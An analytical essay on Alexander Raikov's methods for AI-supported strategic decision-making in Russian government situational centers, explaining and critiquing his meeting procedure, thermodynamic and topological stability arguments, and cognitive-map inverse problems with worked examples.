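# Alexander Raikov on AI-supported strategic decision-making and situational centers in government

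## Raikov's career and idea of a situational center

Alexander Raikov is a Russian specialist in control science, the study of how to steer a machine or an organization toward a desired state. He studies how groups of officials make strategic decisions, and he designs meeting procedures and software for situational centers. These are rooms, or networks of rooms, where officials and experts analyze a situation and decide together. Russian ministries, governors and state companies run many of them, usually to collect data and present it to the people in charge. Raikov wants a center to help a group reach agreement. In his design, a moderator takes the members through a fixed series of questions until they settle on goals and a plan. Software models how the factors they name affect one another and searches for actions that could achieve the goals.

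### From the presidential administration to consulting

Raikov graduated in radio physics from the Moscow Power Engineering Institute in 1974. According to HSE University's staff profile, *Alexander Raikov*, he earned a candidate's degree (roughly a PhD) in 1982 for work on classifying documents automatically, and a higher doctorate in 1993 for work on automating the offices of public authorities. Before he joined the presidential administration, he developed automated control systems for the government.

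His biographies agree that he headed an analytical department in that administration until 1999, but differ on its name and when he started. HSE University lists him as head of the "Information-analytical Department" from 1993. REMIC's *Aleksandr Raykov*, a speaker biography for a real-estate conference, lists the "analytical and information department" from 1992. The author's note to Raikov's *Cognitive Semantics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also gives 1992, but calls the department the "analytical technology department". The first two names are probably translations of the same Russian name. The third could be a loose translation of it or the name of a different unit.

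It is less clear what year he became head of the department. MDWiki's *User:Packtrif/Alexander Raikov*, an unofficial draft and a weak source, states that he developed control systems "prior to 1993" and headed the department from 1992, so perhaps the two jobs overlapped. More of the biographies give 1992, but they probably all draw on Raikov's own CV, so their number proves little. He also coordinated the president's Situation Center. HSE University dates both posts to 1993–1999, while the MDWiki draft dates the Situation Center role to 1996–1999, half as long.

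After 1999 Raikov moved into consulting through an agency, New Strategies. His clients included the presidential administration, the education and economic development ministries, the Moscow city government and Kazakhstan. He also holds a research post at the Institute of Control Sciences of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and Math-Net.Ru's *Raikov Alexander Nikolaevich* lists an affiliation with the academy's Institute of Philosophy. REMIC lists moderating strategic meetings among his services. Raikov has invented the method, sold it, run the meetings and written up the results, which is a reason to treat his reports of success with caution.

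### Situational centers and the Russian network

Most descriptions of a situational center start with the equipment. In *Стратегическое развитие систем управления современных ситуационных центров* ("Strategic development of control systems of modern situation centers"), Evdokimov (2021) describes existing centers as technical systems that record, collect, process and transmit information from remote sites so that duty operators can react quickly in an emergency. He says their forerunners include OGAS, a Soviet plan for nationwide automated management that the state only partly carried out, and Cybersyn, a Chilean project. One early Soviet center dates from 1986, when the country's leaders needed to communicate with the people dealing with the Chernobyl accident.

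A presidential decree of July 25, 2013 (No. 648) aimed to join Russia's situational centers into one distributed system with common rules for working together. The Federal Protective Service, which guards the president and runs secure government communications, supervises the system. A protected video link between government centers already had more than 350 subscribers at the time of the decree, according to *Система распределенных ситуационных центров, работающих по единому регламенту взаимодействия* ("A system of distributed situational centers working under a single set of rules") (Nikitenko, 2013).

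The system has federal, departmental and regional levels. *Состояние и перспективы развития интеллектуальных технологий в системе распределённых ситуационных центров* ("Intelligent technologies in the system of distributed situational centers: state and prospects"), a 2018 set of slides by Ilyin, the network's first deputy chief designer, lists the centers of the president, the government, ministries, security agencies and regional leaders. State companies such as Russian Railways and Rosatom also have centers, and some universities use theirs for training. The software Ilyin lists is mostly for monitoring and forecasting. One program tracks whether officials carry out decrees and instructions, another forecasts unemployment by region, and another collects reports of protests and predicts how much protest each region will see. He also lists expert methods and a form of cognitive modeling,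 as two tools among many.

Construction has been slow. Remizova reports in *ФСО — под контролем* ("Under the control of the Federal Protective Service") that by about 2018, almost five years after the decree, Russia had created 50 centers and was building or modernizing 28 more. Another 31 regions and 26 federal bodies had only plans. At the Kemerovo governor's center, for example, the survey of the premises was finished in 2017, the technical specification followed in mid-2018 and design work started in 2020, according to Evdokimov.

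Remizova's count is now eight years old and too dated to describe the network today. More recent news covers individual centers. CNews' *Ситуационно-информационный центр Минтранса России начал получать от «ЭРА-ГЛОНАСС» данные о ДТП* (2026) reported that the Transport Ministry's center began receiving accident and live traffic data in October 2026 from ERA-GLONASS, the state emergency-call system for vehicles. A month later, ComNews' *СИЦ Минтранса России и Билайн оптимизировали оповещение о нештатных ситуациях* (2026) described an automated service, developed with the mobile operator Beeline, that warns transport sites of emergencies and threats. These reports cover only one ministry, but its center is clearly expanding its data and alert services.

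### A center built from databases or from minds

Raikov objected to that kind of center well before the 2013 decree. In his view, a situational center exists to organize the work of "the collective mind of the people". In *Convergent Cognitype for Speeding-up the Strategic Conversation* (2008), he wrote that some people see a center as the tip of an information-technology iceberg, where all the wires carrying information to executives come together, and he called this view "far from the reality".

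In *Новая парадигма развития ситуационных центров* ("The new paradigm of the situation centers development"), Raikov (2010) reuses the iceberg image from two years earlier but changes the part below the surface. He contrasts a center built from databases with one built from "the minds of experts". In the first, analysts structure the situation, look for repetitions and precedents, and extrapolate. They solve the forward problem of how given actions would affect the group's goals. In the second, the group works out whose interests are at stake, describes the future it wants, and solves the inverse problem of what it would have to do to get there.

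The difference is in priorities. Raikov's 2008 list of tasks for a center includes detecting unusual situations and keeping executives informed, which any data center would also do. His minimal room has a screen, microphones, cameras, keyboards, an electronic whiteboard and a place for the moderator. The 2010 paper also extends the idea to people in different cities. Raikov concedes that this makes agreement harder, because people who exchange only messages and images lose the quick understanding they would have in one room.

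Raikov calls his set of rules and tools the convergent approach, and gives it two aims. The first is stability, which means that the discussion doesn't dissolve into everyone's separate wishes. The second is purposefulness (he writes "purposiveness", or convergence), which means that the discussion moves toward a result within the time available, even if the group can't yet say exactly what it wants. A discussion could achieve one without the other. In slides from 2015, Ermakov, Klimenko, Raikov and colleagues added a third element, complementarity, which they tied to Raikov's ideas about quantum semantics.

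### The meeting procedure

A strategic conversation, Raikov's term for such a meeting, usually has 5 to 35 participants, mostly senior managers who know how the organization runs. The number doesn't depend on the organization's size, though a very large one might include as many as 250 people. Raikov warns that this makes the procedure much more complicated. The group meets for about four to eight hours over one to three days.

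It begins by describing the trouble that brought it together, which may be a conflict or just poor coordination. Then it follows a fixed order. Suppose, as an invented example, that a town council is meeting about its failing bus service:

1. **Main goal.** The group says what it is for. "Residents reach work without a car" would do.
2. **Goal tree.** It divides the main goal into smaller ones, such as shorter waits and cheaper fares.
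3. **Threats and opportunities.** These come from outside: rising fuel prices, say, or a regional grant.
4. **Strengths and weaknesses.** These are internal. The town has a new depot and too few drivers.
5. **Mutual influences.** The group works out which factors affect which. Too few drivers means longer waits, longer waits drive passengers away, and lost fares leave less money to hire drivers. The result is a cognitive map, a diagram of factors joined by weighted arrows.
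6. **Problems.** Members name the problems that follow and judge how important each one is.
7. **Paths.** They choose broad directions of action, such as better pay or fewer routes, and use the map to model the effect of the decisions.
8. **Plan.** They turn the chosen directions into a plan of action.

Steps 3 and 4 are an ordinary SWOT analysis, which the same paper lists among the traditional techniques that are enough in slow or predictable markets. Raikov mainly adds the map in step 5, its use in step 7, and the discipline of the conversation.

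The moderator is responsible for that discipline and puts the questions in order. Participants answer freely but in only five to seven words, enough to name a goal, a cause or a factor. The moderator then leads a short discussion to make sure everyone understands the answer. This helps a group of 35 people work quickly and produces labels short enough to go on a map. However, a seven-word label can hide a disagreement, which the discussion has to bring out.

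Raikov doesn't want the group to settle matters by majority vote. Someone who loses a vote may go along with the decision but stay unhappy, and Raikov compares that unhappiness to a delayed-action mine under the leader. He also found that defining what the group does and doesn't control can take up to a quarter of the schedule for government bodies, compared with perhaps a tenth for a large corporation.

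### The thermodynamic argument for stability

Raikov doesn't rest these rules on experience alone. He also derives the need for stability from physics. People arrive with wishes, thoughts and feelings, and the meeting turns these into things with a definite form, such as phrases, diagrams and plans. He treats this as a physical system with kinetic energy K and potential energy U. Then he draws its boundary so wide that it takes in every outside influence. The system is now isolated, and its total energy E = K + U stays constant. For such a system he writes:

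σ = dS/dt = −(1/T) · dV/dt

Here S is entropy, a measure of disorder, and t is time. Raikov calls dS/dt, the rate at which entropy changes, entropy production (σ). In ordinary thermodynamics T would be temperature, but he describes it only as a "normalization coefficient". V is a Lyapunov function, a standard tool of control theory, and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes. V is lowest at the state where the system should settle, so if V keeps falling, the system is heading for that state.

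The second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. Raikov uses the strict form, σ > 0. Since T is positive, dV/dt must be negative, so the system is stable.

Even before the formula is applied to meetings, its strict condition fails if V represents the total energy E, as Raikov suggests it can. He has just said that E is constant, so dV/dt = 0 and σ = 0. The formula does hold if V stands for E − TS, with T fixed, which resembles what physicists call free energy. But this V includes entropy, so "V falls" and "entropy rises" mean the same thing, and the formula gives no independent reason to expect stability.

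Raikov makes entropy production the condition of stability, but he also warns that a growing rate of chaos leads to "degradation", and that a system which exchanges no information with its surroundings may accumulate too much entropy and become unstable. This seems to conflict with his own formula, in which faster entropy growth in an isolated system makes V fall faster, which should be good for stability. Separating the entropy a system produces from the entropy it keeps would reconcile the claims, since a living body constantly produces entropy and stays in order by passing it to its surroundings. But that requires an open system, and the formula is for an isolated one, where all the entropy produced stays inside.

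Raikov does go on to open the system, with a second condition that he credits to earlier work with S. V. Ulyanov:

dV/dt = P·P′ + (S_int − S_exch)·(S′_int − S′_exch) < 0

P is the level of order in the organization (its plans, procedures and logic of action), S_int is its internal disorder, and S_exch is the chaotic information from outside, such as other people's wishes. A prime marks a quantity's rate of change. As a made-up example, if order is 2 and grows by 0.5 per hour, the first term is +1. If the gap between internal and external disorder is 3 and shrinks by 0.5 per hour, the second term is −1.5. The sum is −0.5, so the meeting is stable. If the gap shrinks by only 0.2 per hour, the sum is +0.4 and the meeting is not stable.

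Oddly, this means that the first term is positive and counts against stability whenever order is growing, even though the purpose of the meeting is to produce a plan. The condition would make more sense if P measured how far the group was from the right amount of order, but Raikov defines P as the level of order itself.

These quantities would be hard to measure in a real meeting. Raikov gives no units or values for them, and he writes elsewhere in the paper that most features of a team escape "quantitative measurement". Entropy is the best candidate, since information theory has a version that applies to opinions. If 20 people split evenly among four goals, the entropy of their choices is 2 bits; if they all pick the same goal, it is zero. But agreement lowers entropy on this measure, so Raikov's first formula would count a group as stable when its members' opinions were diverging. Energy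 has no comparable measure. When Ermakov and colleagues repeated the second condition in 2015, they also changed the meaning of S_exch to a problem's links to other problems, which is easier to do with a metaphor than with a measured quantity.

The argument still offers some sensible advice if it is read as an analogy. Raikov tells the moderator to watch how open the topic is to outside information, how rigid the schedule is, how fast both are changing, and how much disorder the discussion itself creates. A group may go stale if it hears nothing new, or never finish if it accepts every wish. Many experienced chairs would probably agree without appealing to the second law of thermodynamics. The physics adds no evidence for the advice, but a trial could test it by giving similar groups tighter or looser schedules, then comparing how long they take to agree and whether they still support the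 plan some months later. The 2008 paper contains no such comparison.

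## Working back from goals to actions on a cognitive map

Raikov uses physics to keep a discussion stable and the mathematics of inverse problems to make it purposeful. Solving an inverse problem here means calculating back from goals to actions on the cognitive map that the group draws during the meeting.

### How a change spreads through a map

The map is a directed graph in which each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. A weight of 0.8 on an arrow means a stronger effect than 0.2, and a minus sign means the effect falls when the cause rises. The same information fits in a square matrix W, where the entry w_ij is the direct influence of factor j on factor i, or zero if no arrow runs from j to i.

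The idea is much older than Raikov's use of it. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman used "cognitive map" for the picture that a rat or person forms of its surroundings. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod used the term for charts of how politicians reason about causes, and the mathematician Fred Roberts developed ways to calculate with such charts. Axelrod's work showed that people tend to simplify complex situations and overlook feedback, according to Avdeeva and Kovriga (2008), in *Cognitive Approach in Simulation and Control*. This is a good reason to draw the map, since a councillor could know every arrow in the bus example and still miss the feedback loop.

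Avdeeva and Kovriga belong to the Institute of Control Sciences, as Raikov does. They and their colleague Maximov use a linear model, in which each factor changes by this rule:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij · [x_j(t) − x_j(t−1)]

Here x_i(t) is the value of factor i at step t, and the sum runs over all the factors with arrows into i. The term in brackets is the latest change in factor j, so factor i responds to changes in j and not to the level of j. If visitor numbers are high but have stopped rising, they no longer increase congestion.

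The total effect of one factor on another is the sum of the effects along all the paths between them. Avdeeva, Kovriga and Makarenko calculate it in *Cognitive Approach to Problem Solving of Social and Economic Object Development* with the sum I + W + W² + … + W^N, where N is the number of factors. I is the identity matrix, which stands for each factor's own initial change. W holds the direct influences, W² the influences along two arrows, and so on. They use the totals to automate a SWOT analysis, which Raikov's groups do by discussion. An outside factor counts as a threat if its current trend harms even one internal factor, and as an opportunity if it helps some and harms none. Avdeeva, Kovriga and Makarenko also check whether reaching one goal would hinder another.

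### A constructed example

The following map is invented for illustration and doesn't come from any of Raikov's cases. A city can choose how much to put into housing investment (a) and tourism promotion (b), each on a scale from 0 to 1. It wants to raise residents' income (g). Two factors lie in between, visitors (c) and congestion (d). The weights are:

- a→c 0.5 (new housing gives hotel staff somewhere to live, so the city can take more visitors)
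- b→c 0.8
- c→d 0.5
- a→d −0.5 (people live closer to work)
- c→g 0.6
- d→g −0.4

Suppose that all five factors start at zero and the city sets both actions to 0.5. The rule above gives:

| Step | Visitors (c) | Congestion (d) | Income (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.36 |

Income rises to 0.49, then falls back as the extra visitors clog the roads. Nothing changes after step 3, because the map has no loops and its longest path has three arrows.

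The final figure also follows from adding the paths. Housing affects income through visitors (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30), through congestion (−0.5 × −0.4 = 0.20), and through visitors and then congestion (0.5 × 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.10), which makes 0.40. The two paths from tourism promotion make 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32. So:

g = 0.40a + 0.32b

This is the forward problem, and it has one answer for each choice of actions. By the same sums, tourism promotion raises congestion by 0.40b in total. If the city also wanted less congestion, the consistency check would flag tourism promotion as an action that helps one goal and hurts the other.

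### Why the inverse problem is harder

Now suppose the city starts from the goal and asks which actions would bring income to 0.36. Setting both actions to 0.5 would do it. So would housing at 0.9 with no tourism promotion, or housing at 0.1 with full tourism promotion. Every plan on the straight line between those last two also gives exactly 0.36, and the map gives no basis for choosing among them. No plan reaches 0.9, since both actions at full strength give only 0.72.

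In his 2008 paper, Raikov notes that inverse problems are often ill-posed, meaning that a solution may not exist, there may be several, or a small change in the data may change the result greatly. The third problem appears if the city adds a second goal, tax revenue h, whose paths add up to h = 0.40a + 0.33b. Targets of 0.36 for income and 0.365 for revenue have a single solution, with both actions at 0.5. If the revenue target moves to 0.362, a change of less than 1%, the solution jumps to a = 0.74 and b = 0.2. The city would cut its tourism promotion by more than half because of a difference too small for any group of experts to estimate.

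This happens because both goals respond to the actions in almost the same way. Subtracting one formula from the other gives b = 100(h − g), so any error in the gap between the targets is multiplied by 100 in b. With income held at 0.36, the formula also limits revenue to between 0.36 and 0.37. A second goal removes the extra solutions here, but it makes the answer sensitive to small errors in the targets and makes most pairs of targets impossible to reach.

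Regularization, the usual cure, adds information that the equations don't contain. For example, the city could ask for the cheapest plan that gives an income of 0.36. If both actions cost the same per unit, that plan is housing at 0.9 and no tourism promotion. Raikov makes a similar but looser proposal, writing that "human wisdom" can prevent instability by bringing qualitative information into the decision. He probably didn't regard the mathematical side as finished, because his 2017 slides include a strict method of regularization on topological spaces in what looks like a list of research topics, next to an analog optical computer.

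### Searching with a genetic algorithm

Raikov's software looks for actions with a genetic algorithm, which borrows its terms from evolution. In the example it would work like this:

1. **Candidates.** The program makes a population of random plans. Two of them might be (0.8, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.1), with housing first.
2. **Score.** It solves the forward problem for each plan and compares the result with the target of 0.36. The first gives 0.608 and the second 0.152, so both miss by more than 0.2.
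3. **Selection.** It picks plans to be parents, with better chances for those with better scores.
4. **Crossover.** It combines two parents. Housing from the first and tourism promotion from the second make (0.8, 0.1), which gives 0.352.
5. **Mutation.** It makes small random changes. Raising tourism promotion from 0.1 to 0.12 brings income to 0.358.

The program then scores the new population and goes round again until a plan is close enough or time runs out.

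In the abstract of *Convergent decision support system with genetic algorithms and cognitive simulation*, Raikov and Panfilov (2013) state that they built a cloud service on this basis and tested it on real strategies for industries and companies. The abstract contains no settings or test results. Raikov (2017) gives more detail in the slides, which show the loop of scoring, selection, crossover and mutation, with a box for "moderation", presumably the point where a person steps in. A flowchart explains the selection. Each plan gets a share of the total score. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds up the shares until the sum reaches that number, and picks the plan whose share was added last. This is a textbook method, often called roulette-wheel selection. The slides don't give the population size, the mutation rate, the scoring formula or a comparison with any other search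 method.

That comparison would matter because a linear map doesn't need a genetic algorithm. When the effects add up and the actions have fixed limits, standard linear programming finds a plan that meets the targets or proves that none exists. A genetic algorithm is more useful when effects level off or reverse at high values, or when the actions are packages that a government adopts or rejects whole. It also leaves the problem just as ill-posed. With a target of 0.36, it will return one plan from the line, perhaps a different one on the next run. With a target of 0.9, it will move toward (1, 1) without proving that 0.9 is out of reach.

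Andreou, Mateou and Zombanakis had already combined genetic algorithms with cognitive maps before 2013, in a model of the Cyprus dispute (*Soft computing for crisis management and political decision making*, 2004). They used the algorithm on the map's weights, which their earlier method had to recalculate for each new strategy, whereas Raikov uses his to search for actions.

Working back from goals wasn't new either. In Avdeeva and Kovriga's 2008 method, users mark which factors should rise and which should fall. The program simulates what would happen if nobody intervened and finds the factors that move the wrong way. It then traces their causes and searches for other factors that could reverse them. After each step, it starts again from the new state. Avdeeva and Kovriga presented the method at the same Seoul congress as Raikov's paper, which cites Maximov for cognitive modeling. Their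 colleague Kulinich's 2011 review in *Software for situation analysis and decision support* covers inverse problem solving as one of the methods already present in map software.

Raikov took the cognitive map, and probably much of the method for working back from goals to actions on it, from a strong local tradition. He added a genetic algorithm to search for actions, the use of the calculation in a moderated meeting, and a set of conditions from topology that are supposed to make the search converge.

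### The topological conditions

Topology is the study of nearness and continuity without measured distances. It appeals to Raikov because nobody can measure the distance between two ideas. Raikov (2020), in *Accelerating Decision-Making in Transport Emergency with Artificial Intelligence*, writes the problem as an operator A that leads from a space X, the participants and means, to a space Y, the goals. He then sets three conditions:

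- **X is compact.** However one covers the space with open regions, a finite number of those regions is enough to cover it. For plans described by a finite list of numbers, this means that every number has limits and the limits themselves are allowed.
- **X and Y are Hausdorff spaces.** Any two different points have neighborhoods that don't overlap.
- **The graph of A is closed.** If a series of plans gets ever closer to plan x, and their results get ever closer to y, then y is the result of x.

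Raikov calls these three conditions the axioms of a "convergent monad". In category theory, a monad is a way of building new objects from old ones, with a rule for putting an old element into the new object and a rule for merging two layers into one. With lists, for example, any item can become a one-item list, and a list of lists can become a single list. *Algebras of filter-related monads* explains a known link between monads and compact Hausdorff spaces, but that link concerns the existence of limits, not whether a city can reach its goal. Raikov doesn't work out an example of a convergent monad in the 2020 paper, and the name seems to add nothing to the three conditions. He has kept the approach, though, and *Human-Machine Duality* (Raikov and Pirani, 2022) still lists inverse problems on topological spaces among the method's foundations.

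Raikov draws rules for the meeting from the conditions. He turns compactness into the rule that a group should describe its situation with a finite number of factors, and the Hausdorff condition into the rule that the factors should be separate, with a clear border between any two. Writing the problem as an operator from X to Y suggests separating the goals, the resources and the actions that connect them.

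The third rule follows fairly directly, since one can't work back from Y to X without knowing which is which. The first two follow less directly. In the mathematics of inverse problems, a point of X is a whole plan, while Raikov treats points as concepts. The example has infinitely many possible plans and still satisfies compactness, because each action stays between 0 and 1. Even a map with infinitely many factors could satisfy it if each factor had such limits, by a theorem of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. A map that listed "visitors" and "tourists" as two factors might count the same effect twice, but this would not violate the Hausdorff condition.

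A simpler reason to follow these rules is that the number of possible arrows grows much faster than the number of factors. Ten factors have 90 possible arrows between them, and 50 factors have 2,450, too many for a group to discuss in an afternoon.

Tikhonov also proved the standard theorem on stable inverses in the theory of ill-posed problems. If X is compact, Y is Hausdorff, and A is continuous and one-to-one, then the inverse map from achievable results to plans is also continuous. "One-to-one" means that different plans never give the same result. When X is compact, a closed graph can replace continuity, so Raikov's list is close to the theorem's conditions, but it lacks the one-to-one requirement.

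The example meets all three of Raikov's conditions, but they don't guarantee a solution, because 0.9 remains out of reach, or a unique one, because a whole line of plans gives 0.36. With the second goal, the operator becomes one-to-one and the full theorem applies, but the error still grows a hundredfold. Continuity guarantees only that the error in the plan shrinks to zero if the error in the targets does. It doesn't limit the plan's error when the targets are slightly wrong, as they always will be. For a numerical map like this one, the conditions do guarantee that some plan comes as close to the target as possible. For a target of 0.9, that plan is (1, 1).

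Raikov calls his conditions necessary but not sufficient. He is right that they aren't sufficient, but they aren't all necessary either, at least in the mathematical sense. For the operator y = 2x on the whole number line, every target has exactly one solution, and an error in the target is halved when solving for x, even though the number line isn't compact. Perhaps Raikov means only that the conditions are helpful preconditions for a good discussion, which is a reasonable claim but not one that a theorem can establish.

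### Expert weights and feedback loops

These calculations take the weights as given, but the weights are people's judgments. For the Cyprus model, Andreou and colleagues asked experts to rate each influence on a seven-point scale, then converted the ratings to numbers, with "mediocre" becoming 0.54 and "strong" 0.72. If experts in the invented city disagreed over which of those two ratings described the effect of visitors on income, the forecast with both actions at 0.5 would be either 0.32 or 0.44. The higher figure is more than a third above the lower, and experts could disagree about five other arrows too.

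One way to reduce mistakes in the map is to ask more experts. Following a suggestion by Bart Kosko, who developed the "fuzzy" version of these maps, Andreou and colleagues score each expert's experience from one to ten, then take the weighted average of the experts' matrices. This smooths out individual mistakes but not mistakes that the experts share, which are likely if they all work for the same ministry. In *Cognitive tools for dynamic analysis of enterprise business strategies*, Karayev, Mikailova and colleagues (2018) recommend structured interviews, questionnaires and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, but they still consider the reliability of cognitive maps an open question. They also accept that a target may prove unreachable, in which case the managers should revise it or give up the search.

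Feedback loops cause a different problem, because a change can travel round a loop repeatedly, and if the loop is strong enough, the values never settle. In *K-method of cognitive mapping analysis*, Snarskii, Zorinets and colleagues (2016) discuss a map of two factors that influence each other with weights of 2 and −2. The values are around 10³⁰ by the hundredth step, but they settle if the weights are ½ and −½. Snarskii and colleagues argue that the two maps differ only in their units of measurement, so the results shouldn't differ so much.

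This isn't quite right. Measuring one factor in other units multiplies one of the two weights and divides the other by the same number, so the product of the weights round the loop stays the same. Here the product changes from −¼ to −4, so the second map is a different system with much stronger feedback. The example still shows a real problem with expert ratings, because "strong" could be coded as 2 just as well as 0.72. The choice of scale affects the advice even without loops. If every weight in the city's map were twice as large, the formula would be g = 1.2a + 0.64b, and tourism promotion would be about half as effective as housing instead of four-fifths as effective.

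Researchers have several ways to deal with unstable maps, each with a drawback. They can shrink the weights or add and remove arrows, but Snarskii and colleagues object that this replaces the map with a different one, and that nobody knows in advance how the new results relate to the original problem. Avdeeva and Kovriga similarly note that when one group of Russian researchers stabilizes maps by changing their structure, the changes are sometimes hard to interpret in terms of the real situation. Maximov's group prefers to analyze processes that are already stable. The fuzzy maps of Andreou and colleagues keep every value between −1 and 1, so values can't grow without limit, but they may still cycle or behave chaotically.

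Snarskii and colleagues propose a more radical solution. To find the influence of one factor on another, they take all the paths between the two, ignore the direction of the arrows, and treat the result as an electrical circuit in which the weights act as voltages. The answer is always finite, and doubling every weight doubles every influence. However, in their two-factor map, each factor's influence on the other is just the weight of the single arrow between them. The loop has no effect, although revealing such loops was one of the main reasons for drawing a map.

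A more modest precaution would be to solve the problem many times with weights from across the experts' range and keep only the advice that stays the same. In the invented city, housing does more for income than tourism promotion whether visitors' effect on income is "mediocre" or "strong". The city could rely on that ranking more safely than on a forecast of 0.36.

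## What AI does and what people decide

People supply the weights on a cognitive map and the goals, and software can do much of the remaining work. Raikov explains this division of work most clearly in his 2020 paper on transport emergencies, in which rescue teams, police, ambulance crews and officials in different places have to agree on a plan quickly.

### The order of work

Raikov lists eight steps for building and using the map. He assigns two of them, the assessment and the correction of the draft, to the group's leader. The other roles in this table follow from what each step involves:

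| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the first few factors | Participants |
| 2. Estimate some of their influences on one another | Participants |
| 3. Draft the map | Software |
| 4. Assess the draft | Leader |
| 5. Mark the goals and the factors the group can control | Participants |
| 6. Correct the draft | Leader |
| 7. Solve the forward and inverse problems | Software |
| 8. Suggest a decision | Software |

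The list has no step for accepting the decision. Presumably the leader or the officials in charge do that. The leader also has more power than in an ordinary strategic conversation, because one person settles the map instead of the whole group.

To draft the map, the software gathers relevant documents, reduces their words to dictionary forms and trains a neural network on them. It then searches for material that matches each factor and arrow. A rescue team that can't reach the documents can use the trained network instead. Planners outside emergencies could use such help too, since Raikov (2018) counted 57,000 strategic planning documents and 111,000 administrative regulations in a set of slides.

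The software has been much better at finding factors than at drawing maps. It identified factors with 93% accuracy in the 2020 paper's largest test. But in *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation*, Raikov, Giretti, Pirani and colleagues (2024) report only 33% accuracy for creating maps automatically, which they attribute partly to small training sets. That figure seems to mean that a leader would have to correct most of a draft map.

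Raikov never states outright in these papers that AI should assist officials and not replace them. He comes closest in the 2022 paper with Pirani, an Italian engineer, which says that in a system of people and machines, the cognitive semantics "should be built by humans". Two years later, Raikov and colleagues quoted with approval Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who advised leaving to people what is theirs and to computers what is theirs. Neither remark is about officials in particular, so readers have to infer Raikov's view of officials' role mostly from the design, in which software makes proposals and people set the goals and correct the map.

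### Two kinds of meaning in one factor

Raikov bases this division of labor on a distinction between two kinds of meaning. Denotative semantics links a model to things, terms and data. Cognitive semantics consists of the thoughts, feelings and emotions that people associate with the model's factors.

Suppose a city's map contains the factor "trust in the city administration", with an arrow to "support for rebuilding the old district". The factor's denotative semantics might include a survey in which 38% of residents say they trust the administration, the number of complaints, and attendance at public hearings. Its cognitive semantics is what the people in the room have in mind. One official remembers a school the city promised and never built, while another remembers residents falling silent when she walked into a hearing. Both may accept the 38% and still disagree about whether residents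 would forgive one more delay. No document contains this disagreement, but it affects the arrow's weight and therefore the plan.

Raikov and Pirani accept that big data hold numerical traces of people's mental lives, but they don't think signs and symbols can record everything in them. People have to bring in the rest indirectly, through a well-organized discussion.

Raikov's 2021 book on the subject, *Cognitive Semantics of Artificial Intelligence*, has 24 chapters in 128 pages. In the abstract of its two-page last chapter, *Applications* (2021), he states that building cognitive semantics for AI models has already proved effective in practice and significantly speeds up group decisions. Yet in the emergency paper, published less than three months earlier, he called the same task the "most complex and debatable issue" and left it to further research. The two claims conflict if he means in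 the book that he has built cognitive semantics into software, but not if he means only that well-run meetings draw on people's intuition.

### The argument from what cannot be formalized

Raikov doesn't set out his case for keeping people in the process as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. Strategic decisions depend on thoughts, feelings and tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people use without being able to state it fully.
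2. Nobody can formalize these things.
3. Present AI handles only what people have formalized.
4. So people must supply this part of the meaning.

Feelings and unstated knowledge clearly matter when people make decisions in meetings. Raikov and Pirani point out that participants often don't say plainly what they think and have interests of their own to promote. *Strategic Planning Technology*, a Ukrainian paper by Tsyganok, Khrollenko and colleagues (2023), cites a study by the Delphi Group, a consultancy, which found that 42% of the knowledge organizations use exists only in specialists' minds. The figure is old; the paper's reference for it dates from 2011. It supports the view that decisions depend on unrecorded knowledge, but much of that knowledge may be unrecorded only because nobody has asked for it.

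It is hard to show that emotions can't be formalized. Raikov argues that an emotion disappears or loses its creative power as soon as someone tries to describe it. That may be true, but a map only has to include the emotion's effect on what people do. A city can estimate how many residents would oppose a project out of distrust without reproducing what distrust feels like. Raikov's own meetings rely on this, since participants turn their thoughts into short labels and then into weights.

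Raikov and Pirani also argue from physics that thinking doesn't happen only in the brain, or even only in the body, because the brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, which fluctuate and may be entangled with atoms elsewhere. The number of atoms proves little, because the air in a living room has more molecules and an engineer can still learn most of what she needs to know about it from a thermometer and a barometer. Entanglement doesn't support their conclusion either, because it correlates particles but can't be used to send messages between them. Raikov and Pirani acknowledge this in one passage, but in another they say the brain's particles "communicate" with distant ones.

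They also assign cognitive semantics to a mathematical category that meets the compactness and Hausdorff conditions. If it meets those conditions, at least its structure has been formalized.

The 2024 paper weakens the premise further. Raikov and colleagues imagine a chatbot company and draw diagrams of what makes its users stay or leave. Some nodes stand for influences that nobody can define, such as whatever makes users dislike an upgrade that should have pleased them. The paper calls such a thing an eigenform, meaning something that stays stable when an observer keeps probing it. In the simplest case:

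Kb = λb

Here b is the state of the thing, K is probing it, and λ is a number. Probing may stretch or shrink the state but doesn't change its direction. The company can measure an eigenform's effects and compensate for them before it knows what the eigenform is. A person who encounters one can ask the AI to help define it, and the AI can ask a person. This seems a sensible way to share the work, but it also puts an undefined feeling into a formal model.

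These objections would not refute the more modest premise that nobody has yet formalized people's feelings and tacit knowledge well enough to plan without people. Technological progress could make that premise false.

### What language models change

Most of that progress has come from large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. In 2020 Raikov grouped neural networks with logic as having purely denotative semantics. In 2024 he and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4. They argued that models of this type can't take cognitive semantics into account, because they generate text piece by piece from what came before and rely on classical causality.

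They also wrote that a model could take in only about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, but this limit is badly out of date. In a talk at the Institute of Control Sciences, Gubanov (2026), who co-wrote a 2014 book on networked expertise with Raikov, described an increase from 32,000 to 1 million tokens in the stage that began in 2024. He said the next stage, in which models reason before they answer and work as agents, began in 2025. A city could now give a model its strategy, survey results and hearing transcripts in one request.

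The claim that such a model handles only what people have formalized is hard to defend, because it receives complaints, hints and sarcasm in ordinary language that nobody has first turned into logic. If text counted as formalized just because a computer stores it as numbers, a digital recording of a sobbing witness would count too, and the claim would no longer exclude anything.

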